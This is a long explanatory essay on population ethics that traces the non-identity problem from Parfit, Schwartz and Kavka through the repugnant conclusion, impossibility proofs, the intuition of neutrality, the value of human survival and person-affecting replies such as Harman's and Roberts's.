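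*The Paradox of Future Individuals* (Kavka 1982) credits Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with independently discovering the modern non-identity argument. *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (Parfit 1976) used it against Narveson's principle, which favours whatever affects people for the better. Parfit described a woman who will have a child with a disability if she conceives now, and a child without it if she waits two months for an illness to pass. If she doesn't wait, her son cannot say that he would otherwise have been healthy, because he would not have been born. As far as the child is concerned, then, Narveson's principle gives no reason against her choice. The same goes for a policy that benefits three generations and ruins the quality of life for later ones. The principle gives that collapse no weight at all, which goes further than giving the distant future less weight, as someone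 might reasonably do. Parfit thought this indefensible and rejected the principle.

Schwartz, a political scientist, kept the principle and accepted the result. He first published the argument in *Obligations to posterity* (1978). In *Welfare Judgments and Future Generations* (1979), he concluded that the welfare of remote generations cannot justify policies that benefit them but leave us somewhat worse off, and he doubted whether anything else could.

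Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, reconstructs Schwartz's reasoning. People say, for example, that our descendants would be worse off if we failed to conserve energy. They could mean that particular descendants would be worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is false, because those people would not exist if we had conserved energy. Or they could mean that the future society would be worse off, which is possible because the same society could have had different members. Schwartz saw no ethical ground for preferring what is better for a society but better for no person. Carter adds that, on this reasoning, we cannot benefit distant people either. If we clean up the rivers, the people who later swim in them would not have existed had we left the rivers dirty. As Howarth reads Schwartz, our only remaining duty to the future is to avoid creating people whose lives are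 not worth living.

Schwartz and Parfit largely agree about the facts, but they disagree about whether to give up the belief that what is bad must be bad for someone (the person-affecting principle) or the belief that it is wrong to wreck the distant future. Partridge thinks the best response to Schwartz is to concede that his argument is essentially valid and treat its conclusion as a refutation of the principle. This is probably the better choice. The principle seems obvious because we nearly always apply it where the same people will exist whatever we do, and its success there is weak evidence about other cases. A defender of Schwartz can reply that we also formed our sense of wrongdoing on ordinary cases.

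Adams took a position between them. He thought people left without oil or coal in 2140 could not complain that we had injured them, if their lives were worth living. But he also said that if his argument implied there was nothing wrong with squandering the earth's resources, that would discredit it. His chief reason for conserving fuel was concern for the kind of society our actions will produce. He thought this concern could justify real sacrifice by the living, even though nobody in the twenty-second century would be worse off without that sacrifice.

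### The argument in steps

1. Who a person is depends on the egg and sperm from which they grew, so a child conceived at another time would have been a different child.
2. Small changes in people's lives alter when they conceive, and with whom.
3. A large policy makes many such changes, and their effects spread, so after some generations everyone alive owes their existence to the policy.
4. Those people have lives worth living, though worse lives than other people would have had under the alternative.
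5. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
6. So the policy makes none of these people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
7. A choice is bad for someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
8. What is bad must be bad for someone.
9. So, as far as these people are concerned, the policy did nothing bad.

The argument works whether or not bringing someone into existence can benefit them. Even if it cannot, the policy is no worse than the alternative for the people who suffer its effects, and if it can, the policy is good for them.

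The claims about conception are hard to dispute, even if they sound far-fetched. Television closed down an hour early during the British miners' strike of 1974, and Parfit thought this changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asked readers whether they would have been born if nobody had invented railways. Carter shows how such changes spread by imagining one new person who has two children and four grandchildren, none of whom would otherwise have existed. If the number doubles every 25 years, the generation born three centuries later includes 4,096 such people. Each of them may also have children with someone who would otherwise have had children with somebody else.

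Estimates differ on how quickly a policy changes who is born. Adams thought that after a few decades at most, virtually everyone born under a given energy policy would be someone who would not have been born without it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, allowed three centuries for the whole community to change. *Persons in Prospect* observes that the argument rests on an empirical assumption about the effects of such policies. The exact speed matters a good deal for harms that begin within a lifetime, but hardly at all for waste that leaks in a thousand years.

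Later philosophers have attacked the argument at almost every point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Those who hold impersonal theories, such as the total view, deny that what is bad must be bad for someone. Others accept that claim but deny that a choice is bad for a person only if it leaves her worse off. They hold that an act can wrong or harm someone even if she owes her existence to it. Some object to the focus on particular individuals, and say that "future people" can mean whoever turns out to live in the future. Another reply is that any given person's existence was so unlikely under either policy that the worse policy may not have made it any likelier, in which case the comparison in step 6 is mistaken. Some philosophers focus instead on the motives and character of those who choose, and a few accept the conclusion, as Schwartz did.

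### Whether the argument depends on genetics

The first step reflects a suggestion by the philosopher Saul Kripke that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. Parfit showed that a weaker claim is enough: if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed. This claim leaves open whether you *could* have come from other cells.

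Parfit tested the claim on Immanuel Kant. Some philosophers think that to be Kant is to have distinctive properties, such as having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so Kant could have had different parents. But they must still admit that if his mother had not conceived when she did, no other couple would in fact have had a child who wrote the book, unless history produces substitutes for great authors. If being Kant meant fitting a vaguer description, such as "his mother's first child", he could have been conceived at a different time, but this view has absurd results. It implies that Parfit, the second of three children, would have been his own younger sister if his mother had not conceived a child when she conceived him.

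Parfit chose a month because a delay of seconds would typically change the sperm but not the egg. The resulting child would share some of your genes, and he thought there might be no answer to whether that child would be you. Many of the conceptions affected by the miners' strike are unclear in this way. This complicates the argument only slightly, because a child with partly different genes will lead a different life and have children with a different person or at a different time, and nobody disputes that those children are new people.

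The ease with which identities change also complicates the example of the lazy technician. If small changes spread as Schwartz thought, a technician who walks across the site to check a tank also affects who exists two centuries later. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later, and he again assumes that the same child would have been there anyway. He grants that very many of our choices affect who will live, but says that we can usually ignore this because we cannot predict the particular effects. This rule is sensible for someone with Parfit's views, but less helpful to a person who thinks that what is bad must be bad for someone. If burying the glass would have led, through a chain of delays, to a different child being in the wood, then leaving it was not worse for the child it cut. So the problem may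 extend to ordinary carelessness as well as national policy, which makes Schwartz's conclusion harder to accept.

### Depletion and the young mother

Parfit's best-known policy case, Depletion, is a choice between running down a resource and conserving it. In the version in *Reasons and Persons*, running it down makes life slightly better for three centuries. After that, the quality of life is much lower than it would have been under Conservation, but it need not be lower than ours. Under what Parfit calls Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as we do. Under Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do, though far less well than other people would have lived under Conservation.

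Parfit included the milder version because it would be odd to say that people much better off than we are have a right to be better off still. The objection to Lesser Depletion can therefore hardly be that we violate their rights. He concluded that the objection must come from beneficence, our general moral reason to benefit people and protect them from harm, and that we need a new account of it.

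The same problem arises in a single family. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, and because she is so young she gives him a bad start in life, though his life is worth living. We would have told her that it would be better for her child if she waited. This is true if "her child" means whichever child she has, but not if it means the boy she actually had, who would never have been born if she had waited. Parfit had compared this kind of claim in 1976 to the remark that children are taller now than they were a century ago, which does not mean that any child has grown.

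In the 1983 paper Parfit added a second girl, who knows that an illness will make her sterile within a year. If she has a child now, he will have the same poor start as the first girl's son. Parfit saw no objection to her choice, provided she can reasonably expect it not to be worse for other people. The two boys have equally good lives, and neither could have had a better one. The difference is that the first girl could have waited and given another child a better start. If that is right, the objection to the first girl's choice cannot be about her son alone.

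Parfit proposed a principle that fits these judgements, the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, when the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q implies that the first girl made the outcome worse. It does not apply to the second girl, since her only alternative was to have no child. Parfit returned to the same kind of choice decades later in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem*. A woman called Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. He thought most of us would say she ought to wait.

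Q can be uncomfortable for the people it applies to. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive, and he found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit thought we should accept this suggestion, which means only that another child would probably have had a better life. It does not imply that the man's existence is bad, or that a mother who loves him ought to regret having had him.

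### Two medical programmes and 1,000 children a year

Depletion gives us reason to think that a choice can be objectionable even if it is worse for no one. Parfit designed another case to test whether the objection is as strong as it would be if the choice were worse for someone.

Two rare conditions in women each cause the same disability in their children. Doctors can treat one during pregnancy. They cannot treat the other, but it always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can have a child without the disability by delaying conception. There is money for only one of two screening programmes. Pregnancy Testing would prevent the disability in 1,000 children a year who would otherwise be born with it. Preconception Testing would lead 1,000 couples a year to have a child without the disability instead of a different child with it. If 2,000 children a year are now born with the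 disability, either programme would halve the number.

Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He held what he called the No-Difference View, that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is also worse for particular people. If the government cancels Pregnancy Testing, some of the people born with the disability could have been cured, but Parfit assumed they would never find this out. They would then be no worse off than the people born with it if the government had cancelled Preconception Testing instead. They would have been luckier if the government had chosen to cure them, but he did not think this gave them a stronger claim.

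The disagreement becomes sharper if Preconception Testing would succeed in 1,010 cases a year and Pregnancy Testing in 1,000. Parfit would choose Preconception Testing. Someone who counts only effects that are worse for particular people would choose Pregnancy Testing, because cancelling it would be worse for 1,000 children a year, while cancelling Preconception Testing would be worse for none.

Parfit said that he knew more people who agreed with him than people who didn't, which is weak evidence. The philosopher Jeff McMahan also pointed out to him a flaw in the example. A lifelong disability may shape someone so deeply that it is unclear whether a life without it would have been the same person's life in any sense that matters. Adams had said something similar about Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. If she had kept them, her life would have contained very little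 of what she came to care about. If a disability shapes a life this deeply, Pregnancy Testing also seems to replace one life with another, which would explain why the programmes seem equal even if the No-Difference View is false. To avoid this problem, Parfit imagined a disability that affects people only as adults, such as sterility.

Parfit concluded from the case that V, his version of the person-affecting view, is never needed in choices that do not change how many people will exist. V says that it is bad if people are affected for the worse. When the same people exist either way, V and Q always agree. When the people differ but their number does not, V and Q can conflict, and a believer in the No-Difference View will follow Q. Parfit compared V to the claim that it is wrong to enslave whites, which is true but draws a distinction where there should be none. He restricted his conclusion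 to beneficence, so it did not cover promises, gratitude or the ties between parents and children. He also assumed that causing someone to exist cannot benefit them.

Parfit acknowledged an intermediate view, that lowering the quality of future lives is bad in itself, and worse if particular people lose by it. Someone who holds this view can condemn Depletion and still prefer Pregnancy Testing when the numbers are equal. There is therefore a strong case against treating V as the whole of beneficence, but the case for dropping V altogether depends on a judgement about the medical programmes that many thoughtful people don't share.

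### Kavka's slave child

In a case from Kavka's 1982 paper, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave, in return for $50,000. *The Ethics of Procreation* (Kazez 2010) retells the story with a couple who want the money for a yacht. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the child grows up without wishing that he had never been born. The contract is binding from the start. If the couple could back out after conception, they could free this child, and handing him over would leave him worse off than he could have been. But they cannot back out, and if they had refused the deal and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment and had a different child.

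Kavka called the couple's conduct outrageous, and hardly anyone will disagree. This makes the case a harder test for Schwartz than Depletion, where the victims are remote and may be richer than we are. But it does not clearly support Parfit's alternative. Suppose the couple would have had no child without the $50,000. Q then does not apply, because they are choosing between one more person and none. The contract still seems outrageous, although the second girl, who also could not have had a better-off child, seemed to do nothing wrong. Something besides the quality of the lives must explain the difference, perhaps that the couple sell a person. So the case shows that some wrongs leave no one worse off, but it is poor evidence that all such wrongs are failures to produce better lives.

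### Where the argument stops

Schwartz's conclusion does not excuse creating people whose lives are not worth living, because it is false, or at least not obvious, that such lives are no worse for them than never existing. Adams thought that squandering resources may be unfair to future individuals if it makes it more likely that some of them will be so miserable that one would wish, for their sake, that they had never existed. This constrains policy, since nobody can be confident that a long-lasting catastrophe would produce no such lives.

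The argument also does not apply to people already conceived when we choose. If the drums leak in ten years, they will poison people alive today and some children who would have been born anyway. A policy can therefore be worse for many people in its early decades but for nobody in the distant future. Someone who fully accepts Schwartz's argument could still oppose most pollution because of its near-term victims, but would have no such reason to object if all the damage came late.

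Q does not settle which outcome is better when a policy changes how many people exist, as real policies on energy or population almost always do. The non-identity problem remains in these cases, because such a policy can still be worse for none of those people. In the 1976 paper Parfit showed how hard it is to extend a principle like Q to such choices. The philosopher Peter Singer had suggested counting only as many people as would exist whichever policy was chosen. In one version, we take that number of the best-off people under each policy and compare how well they do. Parfit drew three possible populations, which the following numbers roughly represent.

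| Population | More fortunate half | Less fortunate half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at level 100 | 1 million at level 60 |
| B | 2 million at level 85 | 2 million at level 65 |
| C | 4 million at level 78 | 4 million at level 60 |

To compare A with B, we look at the best-off two million in each. They average 80 in A and 85 in B, so B is better. To compare B with C, we look at the best-off four million, who average 75 in B and 78 in C, so C is better. But to compare C with A, we again look at the best-off two million, who average 78 in C and 80 in A, so A is better. Each population is worse than one of the others, so we cannot use the principle to choose among them.

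Parfit gave the name Theory X to whatever principle would cover every case and explain why Q is true. Both the total view and averagism imply Q when happiness is what counts, so Q does not favour one over the other. They disagree only when the outcomes contain different numbers of people, and in those cases each has serious problems. The total view, for example, leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

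The childless ending is an extreme case of different numbers, since one outcome has no later people at all. Q does not apply to it, and a person can accept everything Parfit said about Depletion and still see nothing wrong with a last generation that chooses to have no children. Adams discussed a very similar case, in which a society's present members would be better off, on average, if they let it die out over several generations and saved the cost of raising children. He thought the society might still be justified in keeping up its numbers. Letting it end would not be unfair to children who were never born, because only people who exist at some time can be wronged. But it might be unfair to the community for a member to demand an end to the practice to which he owed his own existence. This argument resembles the claim that we owe a debt to our predecessors, and Barry's doubt about the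 toffee apple applies to it too, since none of us asked to be born.

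## From 1984: value that does not depend on who lives, and what it costs

Parfit responded to the non-identity problem by no longer asking whom a bad outcome is bad for. He predicted that Theory X, once found, would not take a person-affecting form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also seemed obvious to many moral philosophers that the solution was an impersonal theory, with the total view as the standard example. If the welfare in an outcome is what matters, Depletion is worse than Conservation because people's lives go worse under it, whether or not the same people would have existed otherwise.

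This solves the problem for Depletion, but a theory that also covers different numbers of people has to put a value on an extra life. Parfit thought a complete moral theory could not avoid the "awesome question" of how many people there should ever be, but admitted he had no satisfactory answer. He also thought it would be better if officials deciding on nuclear energy did not hear about the non-identity problem, since they would probably choose more wisely if they falsely believed that a later catastrophe would be worse for its victims.

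### Peace, 99 per cent and 100 per cent

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between the first two. If we count only deaths, they are right. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more.

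Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because of what the survivors could go on to do. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. A war that leaves 80 million people alive may leave the rest of that history possible.

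Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians such as Sidgwick would mourn the lost happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the loss of future achievements, which Parfit thought would include the highest ones. His favourite example was secular ethics, which he believed many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

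Both groups must assume that the survivors would recover and that the future would be good on balance. Parfit's argument shows how much history could be at stake, but it does much less to show whether that history would be worth having.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess about what most people think. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80 per cent to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two differences was greater.

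In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. Of the 257 who read the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those agreed with Parfit. The researchers then ran all five versions with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage of those with the expected ranking who thought the last step, to extinction, made the greater difference.

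| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die, not people | 44 | 35 | | |
| People become sterile, and nobody is killed | 47 | 29 | | |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50 | 39 | | |
| Survival leads to a long, utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The sterility version supports the first claim, because fewer people die in it and more participants agree with Parfit, though in the American sample the increase fell just short of statistical significance. This version is also the closest to the childless ending, except that nobody in it chooses to be childless. Even in this version, most participants in both countries did not consider the last step the greater one.

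The utopian version is harder to interpret because it stipulates that the future will be wonderful, which is one of the things a sceptic doubts. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so their answers do not separate concern for future happiness from concern for the sciences and arts. But the results suggest that many people who disagree with Parfit at first do not reject his values. They may not have been thinking about the future, or may not have expected it to be especially good.

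The team ran the American and student replications itself, and nobody else seems to have rerun the three-way comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

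### Ten billion excellent lives or two trillion poor ones

If every extra happy life adds value, enough of them can make up for almost any fall in quality of life. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion. On the total view, the second population is therefore better.

This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. He stated it as the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. He asked readers to picture these lives as uniformly drab, with very little happiness. He compared the larger population to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk but together might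 hold the greatest mass of milk.

Giving up the total view may not avoid this conclusion, because Parfit's mere addition paradox leads towards it without assuming that view. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Outcome | First 10 billion people | Second 10 billion people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | level 100 | do not exist | 1 trillion |
| A+ | level 100 | level 50 | 1.5 trillion |
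| B | level 80 | level 80 | 1.6 trillion |

The two groups in A+ cannot communicate or affect each other. The second group have lives well worth living, so it is hard to believe that adding them makes things worse. In the change from A+ to B, the worse-off gain 30 each, the better-off lose 20 each, and everyone ends up equal, which looks like an improvement. If so, B is better than A+, which is no worse than A, so B cannot be worse than A. Yet many people, including Parfit, are inclined to think it is worse.

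One objection is that the extra people do harm the original ten billion, because their arrival leads to B. Parfit replied by imagining that the world in the ninth century was like A+ and never changed into B. He found it hard to accept that this world would have been better if the worse-off half had never lived. Another objection is that B is not better than A+, but this requires holding that a loss to the best-off people matters more than a larger gain to an equal number of worse-off people. Parfit called this the Elitist View and expected few people to accept it.

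Those who think A+ is better than A have a bigger problem, because the same steps can be repeated. In this example, each round doubles the population and lowers its welfare level by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 21 quadrillion people at a welfare level just below 1.

In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a proof along these lines, in a paper subtitled "Impossibility of Parfit's Theory X". The proof can go from ten billion people to two trillion in one round. We start with the ten billion at level 100, add 1.99 trillion people at level 0.4, and then bring everyone to level 1. The last step raises total welfare from about 1.8 trillion to 2 trillion and leaves everyone equally well off. If adding the people does not make things worse, levelling makes them better, and any two outcomes can be ranked, then the two trillion poor lives are better than the ten billion excellent ones.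 But the levelling takes 99 from each of the ten billion so that the others can gain 0.6 each, and many of us would not call that an improvement, which makes this version easier to reject than Parfit's, with its smaller steps.

### Average and critical-level views, and what each says about extinction

Averagists reject the first step because adding the second group lowers the average from 100 in A to 75 in A+, which makes the outcome worse. Critical-level theorists reject it only when the new lives fall below a level set somewhat above zero, such as 10. They count each life by how far it is above or below that level, so two trillion people at level 1 contribute minus 18 trillion, while ten billion at level 100 contribute plus 900 billion.

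These theories also disagree about extinction. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average level of 40, and that a trillion more will live if humanity continues. The table shows whether, under each theory, extinction now would be better or worse than continuing, leaving aside animals and how humanity would end.

| Average level of future lives | Total view | Critical level of 10 | Averagism |
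|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | worse | worse | worse |
| 30 | worse | worse | better |
| 5 | worse | better | better |
| −5 | better | better | better |

None of these views implies that extinction is bad whatever the future holds. The total view comes closest for anyone who expects most lives to be worth living, but it is also the one that implies the repugnant conclusion.

In the second row, averagism has the strange implication that it would be better if a trillion people with lives well worth living never existed, because their ancestors lived even better. In one of Parfit's cases, every nation dies out except France, whose people are the best off. Under averagism, this can be an improvement because it raises the average.

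Critical-level views have a different problem. With a critical level of 10, adding a million people at level 5 contributes −5 million, while adding 10,000 people in agony at level −100 contributes only −1.1 million. The view therefore implies that creating the people in agony is better than creating the million who would have been glad to be alive. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. A lower critical level makes such cases less extreme but brings the view closer to the repugnant conclusion.

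### Why adding a person cannot be exactly neutral

Many people agree with Narveson that adding a happy life to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and shows how much ordinary reasoning depends on it. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose combined welfare will generally be far greater than their own. Economists leave the descendants' welfare out when they estimate the value of road safety. Broome thinks only the intuition of neutrality could justify this omission.

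He calls it our most common intuition, but the evidence is mixed. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person is added to it, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4. In 2022, Caviola and colleagues found that people thought adding a happy person was good. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated that study for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the result because he expected people's answers to depend on which options they had in mind.

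Broome argues against neutrality, as in Bobby's case, that adding a person at level 1 and adding her at level 2 cannot both be exactly as good as not adding her, because level 2 is better for her and no worse for anyone else. So if neutral means equally good, at most one level can be neutral, and adding someone is good above that level and bad below it. This is a critical-level view (or the total view, if the level is zero), which the intuition was meant to avoid.

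The natural reply is that a world with the extra person and a world without her are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This blocks the argument, since two things can each be incomparable with a third without being equally good. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and still be unable to rank them if the legal salary rises by £500, though law with the extra £500 is plainly better than law without it.

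Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out real harms. Mogensen (2023) illustrates the problem with a two-person example in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | does not exist |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

World 3 is better than World 2, because it has more welfare and the welfare is shared equally. World 2 is no worse than World 1, because adding Beom-seok is neutral. So World 3 is no worse than World 1, even though Afryea has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, was supposed to be neutral.

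Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the population. If neutrality is greedy, the change in population could prevent us from saying that global warming makes the world worse. According to the Harvard Center for Ethics, Broome warned in a lecture that greedy neutrality threatens to undermine our moral assessments of any policy that affects population. He concludes that we should give up neutrality as a claim about goodness, though it may still be true as a claim about what we ought to do.

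In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues that the intuition can be defended if interpreted correctly. Mogensen reports that Rabinowicz and others reject the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. The example of the two careers makes rejecting it reasonable for small losses, because if a large pay rise would not settle the choice, a small pay cut needn't either.

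It is less reasonable for large ones. If lives at level 0.4 fall within the neutral range, the one-round route still shows that two trillion people at level 1 are no worse than ten billion at level 100. Someone who believes in incomparability can deny that the poorer population is better, but cannot say that it is worse, as most people who find the conclusion repugnant want to. Raising the bottom of the range avoids this, but then it must be bad to add people whose lives are worth living but fall below the range. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Broome also objects that the neutral level is vague and that vagueness and incomparability cannot go together.

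### Impossibility proofs and the 2021 statement

After Ng, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of stronger results. The one he published in 2000 shows that any theory that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the people in them, and meets three modest conditions, must imply at least one of three unwelcome conclusions: the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or the claim that a population with equal welfare can be worse than one of the same size whose welfare is unequal and lower in total. One of the conditions is that, of two populations of the same size, the first is better if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the second. Theory X, as Parfit imagined it, therefore probably does not exist.

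*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Broome, Greaves and Ng. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that its other features matter and may be decisive. They add that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles. They do not endorse the repugnant conclusion or the total view.

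They disagree about why. Some distrust our intuitions about enormous numbers, or suspect that we picture ourselves in the populations we compare and so favour the one with better lives. Others think that "barely worth living" makes people imagine lives that are actually bad. Still others argue that rival theories have the same problem once we include people our choice does not affect, such as the dead.

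Averagism illustrates this last point. Suppose that 100 billion people lived before us and that their lives were miserable, averaging −10. If we add ten billion people at level 100, the average over everyone who ever lives becomes 0. If we instead add two trillion at level 1, it becomes about 0.5. According to averagism, adding the two trillion poor lives is therefore better, so adopting averagism does not entirely avoid the repugnant conclusion.

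Late in his career, Parfit came to think he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible. That does not make the repugnant conclusion true, and the statement records agreement among only 29 people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most moral philosophers still find the conclusion repugnant. But the impossibility proofs weaken the conclusion as an objection to any one theory, because they show that the alternatives have serious drawbacks too.

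### Would a world without us be worse?

Mogensen applies these theories to human survival. He compares two histories that share our past, one in which humans die out by some date and another in which they don't, and asks which is better. The second history must leave out whatever causes the extinction in the first. When a bus kills a pedestrian, we measure her loss against the life she would have had without the accident, not against a few more weeks with terrible injuries. Similarly, we should not compare extinction with a world that barely survives the same disaster.

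He counts the welfare of every being that matters morally. This makes the total view's conclusion less certain than it seems when we consider only human lives, because human survival also affects a vast number of animals. Some philosophers think we cause animals so much suffering that our disappearance might be good.

Negative utilitarianism also focuses on suffering, holding that the best outcome is the one with the least of it. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would favour using a weapon that painlessly killed all human beings. Mogensen points out that this doesn't strictly follow, because the animals left behind would still suffer. The view supports the end of all beings capable of welfare, and human extinction only as part of that.

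The procreation asymmetry also seems to favour extinction, though Mogensen thinks the argument for this fails. The argument is that if future misery counts against carrying on and future happiness counts for nothing, the few miserable people who are bound to be born are enough to make extinction better. Mogensen compares two ways of adding the same two people. In the first, both are at level 1, and in the second, one is at −1 and the other at 5. The second is plausibly better, since one person gains more than the other loses. Adding both at level 1 is neutral, so it is no worse than adding nobody. The second option is therefore no worse than adding nobody, even though one of the lives is not worth living.

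But greedy neutrality can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. Someone who gives extra happy lives no weight might still want humanity to survive for the sake of science or art. Mogensen shows that the neutral lives that come with survival could cancel out those benefits, so that extinction would be no worse than survival. This is a problem for Parfit's second group, who care about future achievements and not about the sum of happiness, if they also hold that extra happy lives are neutral.

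In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen took seriously several arguments that extinction would be desirable, but concluded that it would still be very bad. He is more cautious about how good the future will be. Parfit wrote in 2011 that our descendants might make the future very good, and Mogensen replies that this is far from saying that they will.

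## From 1986: attempts to keep ethics about particular people

The total view explains what is wrong with Depletion but implies the repugnant conclusion, and its impersonal rivals have problems of their own. Philosophers therefore had reason to re-examine the non-identity argument, and since the mid-1980s they have denied nearly all of its premises.

### Rights and harm

In 1986 James Woodward argued that we can violate someone's rights without making him worse off. Suppose a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a plane because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but was still unfair to him. Similarly, if everyone has a right not to be a slave, Kavka's couple violate their child's right by having him under the contract, even though he would not have existed without it.

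Parfit replied to such proposals that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. A surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to save his life does not wrong him, because we can assume he would consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty with the case of a couple who are already slaves and cannot escape, so that any child of theirs will be a slave too. Their child has the same right as the child of Kavka's couple, but few of us would say that they do wrong by having him. One reply is that Kavka's couple exploit their child and the enslaved couple do not. This seems right about the contract, but it helps less with Depletion, where the later people may be far better off than we are.

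Other philosophers keep the idea of harm but change its definition. On the usual account, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In Seana Shiffrin's counterexample, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. You may be better off on balance, but the blow still harms you. Elizabeth Harman proposed that an act harms a person if it causes her pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, even if it also benefits her. On this account, Parfit's risky energy policy harms the people whom the leak kills, even though they would never have existed without the policy.

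The definition matters in court too. In "wrongful life" suits, a child with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical professionals whose negligence led to his birth. Most courts reject these claims, because the child must show that the negligence made him worse off, and without it he would not have existed.

Harman's list is so broad that it implies every parent harms every child, since everyone feels pain and eventually dies. A defender who replies that the good in most lives justifies the harm must explain why the good in the life of the 14-year-old's son does not justify the girl's decision to have him. The obvious explanation is that the girl could have had a happier child instead, and that explanation is not about her son.

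### Descriptions, probabilities and motives

Waiting would be better for the 14-year-old's child if "her child" means whichever child she has. Caspar Hare argued in 2007 that this is enough to make it wrong not to wait. Similarly, a headteacher who runs down a school makes things worse for next year's pupils, even if a better school would have attracted different ones. Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle leads from such a claim to the conclusion that the girl acted wrongly. The boy she actually has gains nothing from our concern for whoever might have been born in his place.

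A bolder proposal is that the two possible children would be the same person despite their different genes. But it is hard to believe that you would have existed if your father had never met your mother and had fathered his first child with someone else.

Melinda Roberts accepts that they would be different people but thinks the argument mishandles probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Kavka's couple could conceive any of a trillion possible children. One of them, Harry, would have a welfare level of 20 as a slave and 80 if free. Before the couple choose, Harry's chance of existing is one in a trillion if they sign the contract and about the same if they refuse and have a child anyway, since nobody can tell in advance which conception will follow from which choice. His expected welfare is therefore about four times as high if they refuse. On Roberts's account, the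 mistake is to compare the certainty that Harry exists, which we have only in hindsight, with the tiny chance that he would have existed otherwise.

If the couple would have had no child without the money, Harry seems to have had no chance of existing without the contract. Roberts replies that this only predicts what the couple would have done, and that they could have had a child without signing. Her argument clearly does not apply when the disadvantage is genetic, or when a delay of years guarantees a different egg. Roberts and David Wasserman suggest that when the child's disadvantage is unavoidable, it is less clear that the choice is wrong. If this is also true of the 14-year-old's choice, they have given up one of the judgements that made the non-identity problem seem serious.

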